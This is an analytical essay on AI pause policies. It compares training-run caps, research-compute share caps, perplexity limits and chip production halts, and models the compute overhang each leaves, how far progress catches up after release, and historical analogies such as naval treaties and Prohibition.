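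The AI Futures Project accepts most of these criticisms but still supports the limit, as long as a reasonable outside body judges compliance. Each company now measures loss on its own code, but Larsen and colleagues think a neutral body could easily build a shared test set. They are more worried that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If that happens, the system could probably build smarter successors without crossing the perplexity limit. The limit would then delay the dangerous step very little, so it is hard to rely on without a second limit on later training.

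### Limits on the size of training runs

A cap on operations per run has no effect until developers reach it, and they may be further from it than regulators assume. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often much less (reported by the Chinese technology site 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A cap at the size of the example developer's largest run, 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, would have allowed all of those models.

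Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3.5-fold, so effective compute has been growing about 17.5-fold. Suppose a cap is low enough to matter and covers every stage of training. If it stops the growth in training compute but doesn't slow the efficiency gains, effective compute would grow 3.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale that is 44% of the old rate, so each year under the cap would bring about five months of normal progress. This would be a large and lasting slowdown, but it depends on how fast methods keep improving when nobody can train anything bigger.

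In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers need to find better methods. He listed 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models these were based on. He chose those models because they were the best open models when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail. For each improvement, he added up the operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and recorded how much hardware the researchers had.

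Many of the improvements took little computation to develop. The paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight of Nvidia's P100 chips. A single H100 running at 30% of its rated speed could repeat that in a day and a half. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers only had to test them briefly. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

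Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could have found under a strict cap. He considered limiting their total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and separately limiting their hardware to eight H100s. Either cap would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Both caps are also much stricter than a limit on single training runs, which would let researchers run any number of small experiments.

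The study probably underestimates how much compute research needs. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and the first paper on a method often omits the compute-intensive tests of whether it still helps in a large model. The list also excludes secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google, and all methods for later stages of training. It counts every improvement equally, so half of the listed methods could account for much more or less than half of the progress. But the transformer, which accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, was one of the methods that took little compute to develop. Researchers under a cap would also try harder to save compute than the people who developed these methods did.

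Finding improvements is taking more computation and hardware. The number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding improvements that needed almost no computation, and the hardware used for the whole list about doubled each year. Barnett calculates that if this continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s, so a cap at that level might slow research noticeably. But a developer with a million chips would need only a thousandth of them for such an experiment, and neither a production halt nor a limit on single runs would prevent it. A production halt or a share cap would limit how many such experiments the developer could do at once.

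### Why an absolute cap has to fall

How fast an absolute cap loosens depends on how quickly methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a regulator wants to prevent models more capable than 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations can produce today. After two years, it would have to lower the cap to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations at the slow end of that range, or about 7 × 10²² at the fast end.

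The high estimates may overstate progress under a cap, because limiting run size would prevent the gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to larger runs. But even threefold progress would force a regulator to keep lowering the limit, and companies would have to accept a ban on runs of a size that was legal a year earlier.

Lowering the cap also stops working once a dangerous run fits on unmonitored hardware. At the sixtyfold rate, today's 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations would shrink in three years to an amount one H100 could do in under seven weeks. Developers might evade the cap sooner by splitting one run across several small clusters, each below the size inspectors watch. Barnett says that control through compute would probably become impossible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A government also can't wait until such a model exists to tighten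 the cap, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

Barnett therefore thinks governments would need some restrictions on research itself to restrain AI for more than a few months. Half of the improvements in his catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, and MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Restricting research means keeping track of researchers and interviewing them about their work, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. Such restrictions would also work less well once AI could do the research.

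### When a share cap becomes weaker than a production halt

Of the caps described here, a share cap is the easiest to compare with a production halt, because both limit total research compute. Suppose two developers start with equal fleets and use 64% of their chips for capabilities research. One of them has to cut this to 15%, but its fleet keeps growing by a factor of G each year. The other keeps its 64%, but its fleet stops growing. After t years, measured in units of the starting fleet, their research compute is:

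share cap: 0.15 × Gᵗ

production halt: 0.64

The capped developer starts with less than a quarter as much research compute as the halted one. It catches up when Gᵗ reaches 0.64/0.15, or about 4.3. At threefold growth this takes 16 months. By then the capped developer has done much less research in total, so its cumulative research compute catches up later, when:

0.15 × (Gᵀ − 1) / ln G = 0.64 × T

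At threefold growth, T is about 2.2 years. Both dates depend heavily on how fast the fleet grows.

| Annual growth of the fleet | Capped developer has more research compute after | Its cumulative total is larger after |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 25 months | 3.5 years |
| 2.5-fold | 19 months | 2.7 years |
| 3-fold | 16 months | 2.2 years |
| 3.3-fold | 15 months | 2.0 years |

Methods build up over time, so in the basic model from Whitfill and colleagues, with β at 1, algorithmic efficiency depends almost entirely on all the experiment compute used so far. The capped developer's methods therefore catch up after about 2.2 years at threefold growth, or 2.4 years with β at 0.5. Its best models catch up sooner, after about 19 months at threefold growth or 23 months at 2.5-fold growth (with β at 1), because by then it has enough compute for larger training runs that make up for its weaker methods.

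After that the gap widens quickly. At threefold annual growth, the capped developer has six times as much research compute as the halted one after three years, and 57 times as much after five. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the capped developer has 23 times as much after five years.

The 64% comes from an invented example, so the exact dates are unreliable. A developer that starts with half its chips in research, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, loses less under the cap, and its research compute overtakes the halted developer's after 13 months at threefold growth. The level of the cap matters more than the starting share. With a 5% cap, the capped developer's research compute takes 28 months to overtake the halted developer's, and its cumulative total takes 3.6 years to catch up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies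 publish how they allocate their compute, which would make the comparison much more reliable.

The comparison also assumes that the halt takes full effect on the first day. If the halted fleet grows by a quarter as buyers install chips they already have, the crossing comes two to three months later. It comes another two to three months later if the halted developer also moves chips from serving customers to research, raising research's share from 64% to 80%.

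Which pause slows AI more therefore depends on when AI becomes dangerous. If both began in January 2027, the share cap would allow less research than the halt until between spring and late summer 2028, assuming 2.5- to threefold growth. Kokotajlo's figures put fully automated coding at around spring 2028 without any pause, and the estimates above suggest that either measure would delay such a milestone by roughly a year. By 2029, though, the capped developer would have several times as much research compute as the halted one, just as AI was beginning to do the research, so the halt would slow later progress much more.

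A regulator could remove this disadvantage by lowering the percentage. If the developer's fleet tripled each year, the regulator could keep the cap at 15% for 16 months and then reduce it steadily, to 7% after two years and 2.4% after three. The capped developer would never have more research compute than the halted one, and for the first 16 months it would have less. But after three years, the capped developer would have to keep almost 98% of a fleet 27 times its original size out of capabilities research, and inspectors would have to detect any violation.

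## How much unused capacity each pause builds up

A developer that has to keep almost 98% of its chips out of capabilities research can use them to build better models when the cap ends. The longer the factories have kept running, the more chips it has. A production halt mostly avoids this overhang. But other things besides chips can build up during a pause, and some kinds of limit hold back more of that buildup than others.

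### What can accumulate

Epoch AI found that demand for tokens is outrunning supply, so companies under a training cap would probably sell most of the freed capacity to customers instead of leaving chips idle. In Larsen and Dean's example, about 70% of the chips taken from capabilities research go to customers, and the rest go to misuse screening and other research. The idle share stays at 7%, and little of it could be put to use, because they define idle compute as spares, downtime and new racks not yet in use. The overhang is mainly in the diverted chips, and a company would have to turn away paying customers to get them back.

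Better methods can also accumulate if researchers discover them but a limit stops developers from using them. Finished models can accumulate too, if a rule makes a company wait before using them. Some unused capacity would build up even under the strictest option from the AI Futures Project, in which companies may use their chips only for outside customers. Companies might generate training data early and save it, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

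After a production halt, the unused capacity is mostly outside the AI companies. Investors have money they could not spend on chips, designers have plans for better chips that nobody has made, and some new data centres are nearly empty.

Unused methods can also leak, as Larsen and colleagues point out, and a developer that never agreed to the pause could then use them while everyone else waited.

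### Three years at threefold growth

Suppose a pause lasts three years and the world's stock of chips triples each year unless the pause prevents it. A developer whose fleet grows at the same rate ends up with 27 times as many chips as it started with.

Under an absolute cap on the size of training runs, the largest legal run does not grow during the pause. Once the cap is lifted, the developer can give a run the same fraction of its larger fleet as before, which makes the run 27 times as large. The example run grows from 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations to 7 × 10²⁷.

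Under a 15% share cap, the developer puts 15% of its new chips into capabilities research as they arrive, so much less builds up. If it would otherwise use 64%, its research compute jumps on release by:

64% / 15% = 4.3 times

The jump depends only on the two percentages because the size of the fleet cancels out, so it is the same after one year or ten. A developer that used half its chips for research before the cap would see a 3.3-fold jump. One that used 64% would see a nearly 13-fold jump if the cap were 5%.

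Under a production halt, the developer has the same chips on the last day as on the first, less any that have failed, so there is no jump when the halt ends. It has probably also used up its reserve of movable chips and can't draw on that reserve again.

The absolute cap's jump depends on how fast the stock grows. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year for three years, the rate Juniewicz and You found for new capacity, the jump would be about 16-fold. At the 3.3-fold a year that Emberson measured for total capacity, it would be about 36-fold. The share cap's jump is 4.3-fold at either rate.

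If a regulator kept lowering the share cap to match a production halt, reaching 2.4% after three years, compute for research would jump about 27-fold (64/2.4) when the cap was lifted. Any training cap that holds research compute constant while chip factories keep running builds up an overhang as large as the growth in the chip fleet.

The true overhang would be smaller if companies cheated, because they would already be using some of the supposedly held-back chips for research. Larsen and Dean argue that strong auditing could limit errors in the reported shares to about 6%. If that means 6% of the whole fleet, a company that reports 15% could really be using 21%, and its jump would be 3. An error that size would be 2.5 times as large as a cap of 2.4%.

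### Adding better methods

Under a cap on operations, developers can apply each improvement in methods to their next legal run. Most of the gain from better methods therefore comes during the pause, and only the gain from the chips is delayed until it ends.

The table uses the basic model of compute and progress from the earlier sections, with β set to 1 and methods initially improving 3.5-fold a year. The figures are multiples of the level at the start of the pause. The largest training run uses a fixed fraction of research compute unless an absolute cap limits it.

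| After three years | Efficiency of methods | Largest run's effective compute just before release | Just after release | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap | 27 | 27 | 740 | 27 |
| Share cap of 15% | 7.6 | 48 | 210 | 4.3 |
| Production halt | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | None |

It is a coincidence that efficiency and the fleet both grow 27-fold under the absolute cap. Under that cap, experiments continue on a growing fleet, so researchers find as many improvements as they would have without a pause. In this model, the developer could in principle return to the level it would have reached without one, which is also 740. The share cap and the halt slow research, so some of the progress never happens and can't be released later. With β at 0.5, efficiency rises to 31, 11 and 8 in the three cases, and the jumps don't change.

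The model assumes that a better method helps small and large runs equally. If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right that some methods help much more at larger scale, developers would not get part of the benefit of those methods until an absolute cap was lifted, and the jump would be more than 27. Developers would also have those methods after a production halt, but they would need new chips to get the extra benefit.

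### Which kind of limit builds which kind of overhang

In December 2026 Larsen and colleagues concluded that almost every proposal for slowing AI builds up an overhang of some kind. A limit on perplexity leaves unused algorithms. Moving compute away from capabilities research leaves chips that a company can move back. A waiting period before companies may use a new model leaves them with a finished model that is better than the one they are allowed to use.

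They think a perplexity limit would create a significant overhang. A company would still have a reason to look for better pretraining methods, even though it couldn't use them to go below the agreed level. If the developers relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, that company could advance very quickly and perhaps get close to its original trend. Their projection assumes a cap on capabilities in general, whereas OpenAI's proposal would hold back somewhat less because post-training could continue.

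Unused chips would also build up under such a limit, because better methods reduce the operations a developer needs to reach the permitted perplexity while its fleet keeps growing. In the three-year example, both factors of 27 would take effect when the pause ended, and the effective compute available for pretraining would jump 740-fold. An absolute cap on operations lets developers benefit from better methods during the pause, which makes it a weaker limit but also leaves a smaller jump at the end. To reduce the overhang, Larsen and colleagues would add a limit on progress in pretraining methods, and they have published a version of that rule.

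The overhang from a waiting period doesn't grow the longer the rule stays in force. Under the nine-month version, a developer's best model is about nine months ahead of the one its researchers may use. Releasing this overhang requires no further training. Nine months could also contain far more progress once AI does most of the research.

The jumps are easier to compare as months of progress. The same model converts effective compute into the length of task that AI can do, then converts that length into months of progress at the old rate.

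| Limit, after three years | What has built up | Size of the jump in normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on all capabilities | Methods and chips | About 30 months |
| Absolute cap on training runs | Chips | About 15 months |
| Nine-month waiting period | Finished models | Up to 9 months |
| Share cap of 15% | Chips serving customers and other research | Six to seven months |
| Production halt | Money, chip designs, empty data centres | None immediately |

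These estimates are upper limits, because they assume that developers use all the unused capacity at once and lose no time in retraining. They also don't measure how much each pause slowed AI while it lasted, so an estimate of zero overhang could mean that the rule had no effect.

### Money and chip designs after a production halt

Epoch AI's figures for chip purchases in the last quarter of 2025 add up to about $60 billion, so at that rate three years without buying chips would free up about $720 billion. Investors would put much of it into other things. Even if they kept it all in cash, they could spend it on chips only as fast as factories made them, so a rush of money would mainly raise prices at first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also argues that investors would rather scale up in tenfold steps, checking the returns after each, than pay for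 a thousandfold increase at once.

Better designs matter more, because they speed up every new chip. If designers kept improving designs on paper at the 1.35-fold yearly rate in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the first chips after a three-year halt would be about 2.5 times as fast as the last ones before it.

When the stock of chips is growing threefold a year, factories are adding capacity at about 1.1 times the existing stock per year. If they reopened after a halt at their old output and made the old designs, the stock would be 2.1 times as large after a year. With chips 2.5 times as fast, it would be 3.7 times as large. That is somewhat faster than the normal threefold growth, so a halt leaves some overhang, but the extra capacity arrives over a year instead of on the first day.

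Even this is generous, since it assumes that the factories restart at full output and that designers learn as much without making chips as they do now. A treaty could also restrict the design work, as MIRI's draft would.

### Would a fixed budget buy 64 times as much?

An older estimate from a forum discussion put the overhang much higher. A commenter noted that Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card was four times as good as the 3090 at running AI models. If Nvidia released three more generations during a three-year pause, each with the same gain, a fixed budget would buy 64 times as much compute (4 × 4 × 4). The commenter allowed another factor of 64 for better algorithms and a factor of 8 for larger budgets, which would make the first run after the pause about 32,000 times larger.

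Measured performance per dollar has improved far more slowly. Epoch AI finds that it has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Over three years, that is a 3.3-fold gain, with a range of 2.5 to 4.6. Growth was uneven, at only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years at the faster rate would still give only an 8-fold gain. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, so a 64-fold gain is more than the company achieved over several generations of chips.

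The estimate is wrong because it treats one comparison between consumer cards as the yearly gain per dollar. New generations usually cost more, and they don't arrive every year.

The case for a large number is stronger if the question is how much AI work a budget buys. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result has fallen five- to tenfold a year, which would be 125- to 1,000-fold over three years. But that includes better models and cheaper ways of running them, and the forum estimate counts software separately. Rated speed does miss some of the hardware gain. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If that extra 1.8-fold applied to prices every year, and all of it came from hardware, a fixed budget would buy about 18 times as much AI work after three years.

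The commenter's total falls from 32,000 to about 1,100 with the measured price trend, 3.5-fold yearly gains in algorithms and the same eightfold increase in budgets. That is still very large, but it compares the end of the pause with the start. Under a cap on operations, developers would already have used most of the algorithmic gains.

The price trend also shows that cheaper computing accounts for only a factor of 3.3 in the 27-fold growth in chips, and higher spending accounts for the other factor of 8. The overhang under an absolute cap therefore depends on whether companies keep buying chips that they can't use for bigger runs. In the same forum discussion, another participant argued that a pause would reduce demand and make chipmakers invest less. The commenter replied that Nvidia also sells to gamers and that people would keep using existing models. Gamers matter little now that AI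 accounts for the vast majority of demand, but the shortage of capacity for customers strengthens the point about existing models. A cap would probably slow the growth of the stock of chips without stopping it.

### Davidson's arithmetic for Plan A

Plan A would build up more computing power than any of the pauses above, because it holds back software while the chip supply grows for a decade. In his Forethought essay, Davidson calculates the effect this buildup would have if the deal between America and China collapsed.

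The plan's compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030, which gives about two orders of magnitude, or 100-fold growth, by the start of 2033. Another year at that rate and six at roughly 0.2 add nearly two more, so by 2040 the stock has grown by another factor of 100. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

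- by 2033: 5 × 5 = 25 times faster
- by 2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, or roughly 600 times faster

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year on the chips of 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The result for 2040 is very sensitive to the factor of five, which is raised to the fourth power. The simulations of a tenfold compute shortage described earlier gave an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 for this factor. Those values would make the explosion between 12 and 64 times faster in 2033, and between 150 and 4,100 times faster in 2040. By the same rule, an absolute cap that let the chip stock grow 27-fold in the three-year example would make a later intelligence explosion about ten times faster than one on the original chips, while a production halt would leave its speed unchanged.

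Davidson adds that forbidden algorithms build up as well as chips. The governments in Plan A decide which published algorithms are too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the deal could use all the forbidden ones almost at once. The number of potential cheaters also grows, because in *AI 2040* dozens of companies around the world are catching up with the frontier.

### Experiments that take time

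One reader of Davidson's essay objected that research has steps that extra chips can't shorten. If researchers have to wait a week to see how an attempt went, making more attempts in parallel won't get them the first result any sooner. To fit a year's progress into a day, AI would have to get around nearly every such delay immediately, with no time to test its workarounds. Another reader expects retraining to be the slow step, because today's models learn difficult new skills through training, not by reading notes.

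Even a small amount of unavoidable waiting makes a big difference. If some fraction of the original year can't be shortened, and extra chips speed up everything else by Davidson's factors, the intelligence explosion takes this long:

| Part of the year that chips can't shorten | With the compute of 2033 | With the compute of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
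| 10% | 50 days | 37 days |

The objection is therefore strong against the 2040 figure and much weaker against the 2033 one. The estimate also accounts for part of the objection already, since a fivefold speedup from ten times the chips allows for some of the research not speeding up in proportion. An intelligence explosion that takes 50 days instead of a year is still a serious problem if governments need months to understand what is happening. Nobody has measured how much of AI research has to happen in sequence, or whether AI researchers would find ways to reduce that amount.

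### How the authors of Plan A answer

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* points to two answers from Plan A, a supplement on the subject and a proposal called mutually assured compute destruction, which is meant to stop anyone from using the stored chips. America would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted messages. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country caught the other cheating, it could destroy the other's chips before the intelligence explosion had gone far.

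This has to work faster than the explosion it is meant to prevent, so it gets harder as the stock grows. Davidson thinks a delay of several days in detecting a violation could be fatal, because the cheat might already have finished or have copied its model weights elsewhere. He worries most that governments wouldn't carry out the threat. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, and both would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. He thinks China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because countries would keep some chips in storage, out of reach, and by his calculation China would be left with a tenth of America's compute, down from half.

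Larsen and colleagues, two of whom also wrote Plan A, give a more general answer in their discussion of perplexity limits. An overhang makes a pause harmful only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. The limits might also stay in place, or governments might lift them gradually, so that the unused capacity is never put to use all at once.

By that standard, a collapse of Plan A in 2033 looks tolerable if every week is equally valuable, because the world would have gained about three years and lost fifty weeks of a year-long intelligence explosion. But the overhang takes away weeks late in the explosion, and the AI Futures Project argues elsewhere that this time is the most valuable, because the risks are greater and researchers have much more capable AI to help them.

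How much the extra chips matter depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk was 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented a software-driven explosion, the extra chips could cause the event that the pause was meant to prevent.

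## Whether progress catches up once a pause ends

The jumps calculated above assume that developers use all their unused capacity as soon as a pause ends. They could probably make up most of the lost progress after a training cap, because they would already have the chips. A production halt would leave them behind by almost the full length of the halt. Other technologies have seldom caught up after an outside interruption, but few are similar enough to AI to show whether it would.

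### Catching up or starting again

AI Impacts describes two simple models. In the catch-up model, capabilities follow an underlying curve that keeps rising during the pause, and developers catch up to it once the pause ends. In the delay model, progress restarts from where it stopped and continues at its old rate, so a three-year stop leaves AI permanently three years behind where it would have been. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

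Whether progress catches up also matters to a company thinking of pausing alone. The company would keep most of its lead if it could catch up afterwards, but would otherwise lose as many months of lead as it paused for. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week wait set the company back only two or three days, which is close to full catch-up. But Anthropic's research continued during the wait, so the estimate is a poor guide to stricter pauses.

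OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year, a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have had about 1/150 of the effective compute. Restoring progress after a pause therefore requires both plenty of chips and methods that researchers kept improving during the pause. They can keep improving methods under most training caps, but only slowly under a production halt.

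The equations from Whitfill and colleagues don't assume either model, so they can show which one each kind of pause resembles. The table applies them to a three-year pause, with chips growing threefold a year whenever factories are running and β set to 1. It gives the number of months by which a developer trails the level it would have reached without a pause. (These months are slightly longer than the "months of normal progress" used for the jumps above, because threefold growth in chips gives slower progress than the historical trend.)

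| Months behind | Just before release | After the first full-size run | One year after release | Three years after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share cap of 15% | 15 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Production halt | 28 | 28 | 32 | 35 |

After an absolute cap is lifted, a single generation of models would make about a year and a half of progress at once, and growth would then return to normal. If the first new run were only about three times as large as the last one, and later runs grew at the usual pace, the delay model would be more accurate.

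Lifting a share cap would produce a smaller jump, followed by a year of unusually fast progress. When compute triples every year, two thirds of all the experiments ever run took place in the past twelve months, so a company that returns to full research on a large fleet of chips soon makes up for the experiments it missed.

After a production halt ends, the developer falls further behind. Its methods are by then unusually good for so few chips, which means its researchers have already found the easier improvements. In the first year after release, its methods improve only about 1.5-fold, compared with 2.8-fold if there had been no halt. Progress then gradually returns to its old rate. The gap also grows with β at 0.5, from 25 months at release to 33 months three years later. The better chip designs from the previous section might recover about two months. These estimates optimistically assume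 that the factories reopen at full output on the first day.

### Why the return might be incomplete

The table also assumes that a developer can use 27 times as many chips in a single run as soon as the law allows. AI Impacts doubts this, because engineers learn from each run how to do the next. A run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Developers who made the jump in one step would have to solve at once the problems they would normally solve over several generations of models.

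Progress in AI also speeds up later progress, because better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, produce useful data and help with the next round of research. AI Impacts concludes that full catch-up is less realistic than a simple curve suggests, because a pause weakens all of these effects. How much it weakens them depends on the kind of pause. Under a share cap, a company's sales would still grow, but its best model would be well behind the one it could have had.

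There is an argument that a chip shortage could leave AI ahead of its old trend. While chips are plentiful, researchers look for methods that make good use of the next, larger fleet of chips. If the fleet stopped growing, they might try riskier ideas for getting far more from the same hardware, and some of those ideas might also work at larger scale once new chips arrived. DeepSeek's efficient training gives this some support. AI Impacts is sceptical because companies already have every reason to look for such methods.

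### Interruptions in other technologies

In December 2023 one researcher published a search for the same pattern in other technologies, covering several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and a set of 21 historical case studies. The researcher found that when an outside event stops a technology while an important input to it keeps improving, as chips might during an AI pause, the technology mostly does not return quickly to its old trend.

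The land speed record came closest to catching up after a pause. It stopped rising in 1939, when industry turned to the war, and made no significant progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years before stalling again just short of the old trend line.

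Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, with a steady trend, a pause, and a quick return to the trend. But the pause had a technical cause. Moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth required three changes at once, while most earlier moves had needed one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and switched to another. Neither case shows what happens after a government-imposed pause.

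Prohibition banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 until its repeal in 1933. Industry became more efficient in those years and other countries kept making alcohol, so American producers might have restarted with much lower costs. No consistent price data cover the period, but people drank less after repeal than before the ban, which doesn't suggest that costs fell suddenly.

Nuclear reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. If the old trend had continued, reactors would now be a million times cheaper, but nobody expects looser rules to bring costs down that far. Supporters of looser rules hope for a tenth of today's costs, roughly a return to the 1960s. One reader thought nuclear power did have an overhang, because companies have hardly used several generations of better reactor designs. But the reader expected growth to be slow at first,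 while companies rebuilt a workforce and suppliers, and to speed up only later. AI might follow a similar path after a long production halt.

### The navies between the wars

In the discussion that followed, a reader suggested the Washington Naval Treaty as a historical comparison. The treaty almost stopped battleship construction until it lapsed in 1936. The American navy's tonnage grew 5.8-fold between 1940 and 1945, and its carrier fleet grew 8.4-fold, counting each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one. Aircraft designers had kept working through the treaty years, so the navy could put much better planes on its new ships.

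The researcher then looked at naval tonnage for many countries from 1865 to 2011. The American figures seemed to show catch-up growth, and the Italian ones perhaps did too, but those of the other great powers did not. The data are poor because they mix warships with supply vessels and active ships with reserves, and in places they appear to be wrong by a factor of ten. A simpler explanation for the American growth is that the country was at war. A naval historian in the discussion doubted that America would have had thirty large carriers in 1945 with neither a treaty nor a war.

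The naval case is therefore weak evidence that a pause by itself leads to faster growth afterward. It is better evidence that the pace after a pause depends on why the pause ended. A country that leaves an arms treaty because it expects a war will build as fast as it can, whatever the old trend was. An AI pause that broke down during a crisis could have the same result.

### How closely these cases resemble AI

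Under a training cap, customers for existing models would go on paying for better chips, just as aircraft makers paid for better engines while nobody was building cars to break the land speed record. A production halt would end that funding because there would be no new chips to buy.

The differences between record-breaking cars and AI mostly suggest that AI would catch up faster. A record-breaking car costs tens of millions of dollars at most, and its builders took about five years to use an engine that was already on sale. AI companies spend thousands of times as much and would have plans ready for the day a cap ended. AI can also help researchers design the next system, which a faster car can't do.

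The number of graphs also makes the search look stronger than it is, since most of them show technologies that nobody banned. Only the cases with an interruption from outside test whether progress catches up, and they are too few and too varied to give a rate. Still, they make it unreasonable to treat full catch-up as the normal outcome.

### Whether demand would survive the pause

People sceptical of overhang argue that a pause slows the inputs to AI as well as AI itself. Companies would buy fewer chips and build fewer power plants and data centres, and fewer students would enter the field. Each of these would take time to recover, and some steps have to follow others. Progress would return quickly to the old trend only if all of these inputs had kept growing as usual during the pause.

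The chip shortage of 2023 seemed to support this. Manufacturers had not built enough capacity even during a boom, so they would presumably build less if their largest customers had to stop training. Others replied that the shortage showed only how long factories take to build, or that Nvidia had little competition and gained from keeping supply tight. If supply limits growth, a moderate fall in demand would shorten the queue for chips without reducing the number made.

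The strongest reply is that capping only the largest runs leaves nearly all the demand for chips in place. If the five best-equipped developers all divided their chips as OpenAI did, their final training runs used about 2% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025. Banning all their research would have freed about 19% of those chips. One participant in the debate guessed that capping only the largest runs would leave 90% of the overhang problem. Such a cap might even attract new investors, because smaller companies could catch up while it held the leaders back.

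These percentages count only the chips in direct use. Investors make part of today's spending because they expect much better models, and they would cut it if they expected a cap to last. Students would probably respond more slowly, since a pause of a year or two is shorter than a degree. The demand argument is therefore fairly weak when applied to a short cap on large runs, and gets stronger as the cap becomes broader and longer.

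### Sudden repeal, breach and gradual release

AI Impacts points out that progress can be fast after a cap only if developers are able to catch up and the cap either ends suddenly or does not bind everyone.

A cap could end suddenly if the legislature lets it expire, developers meet a condition for lifting it, or a court strikes it down. A government might also repeal it after political opinion shifts or a rival's breakthrough alarms officials. Repeal is less common than people tend to assume, because the coalition that won a ban usually still exists when the ban comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposed it has less money. About 40% of policies that narrowly won American state referendums were still in force a century later.

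When bans end, some restrictions often remain. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The next year, a conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with guidelines that prohibited some experiments and set conditions for others. Regulators have since relaxed several of those guidelines, but the rules are still stricter than they were before the halt.

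A breach by one party is more dangerous than a general repeal, because a single developer gets the whole jump while the others are still obeying the limit. In the three-year example, a company that broke an absolute cap could be 18 months ahead of equally equipped rivals after one training run. The rivals would then have to abandon the cap quickly or accept its lead. Before the naval treaty lapsed, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left. A country that broke a production halt would first have to get new chips made, which would give other countries more time to react.

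A regulator can avoid the jump by raising the cap in steps. Suppose the largest run the fleet could support is 27 times the legal limit when release begins, and the fleet keeps tripling each year. The limit would have to rise ninefold a year to close the gap in three years, or about 5.2-fold a year to close it in six. The slower rate is close to the pace at which frontier training compute has grown since 2020. But a six-year release would keep developers under the cap for nine years instead of three, and it works only if governments can keep to the schedule.

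It may be better never to freeze the limit. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests caps that rise from the start, at a rate regulators can change as evidence comes in. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would prefer to pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would want America to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

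### When catching up makes a pause harmful

The test that Larsen and colleagues proposed, whether faster progress afterwards costs more than the extra time was worth, can be written as a formula. Let c be the fraction of the delay that developers win back after release. Each month gained during the pause then costs c months later on, when AI is more capable. The pause does net harm if:

c × value of a later month > value of an earlier month

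Under the delay model, developers make up none of the delay after a pause (c = 0), so the pause can't do harm by shortening a later stage of AI. If they make up all of it (c = 1), the pause only moves time from a later stage to an earlier one, which does harm if the later time is more useful. If they make up half, the pause does harm only if a month at the later stage is worth more than two at the earlier one.

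Extra time is probably worth more later, because researchers will have more capable AI to help them. AI Futures Project observes that holding research to a constant percentage of compute adds most of the extra time at fairly low levels of capability, the opposite of what the project wants. According to the June essay, a pause that begins and ends before the "critical window", the range of capabilities where safety work achieves the most, may add no time inside that window, or may even shorten it.

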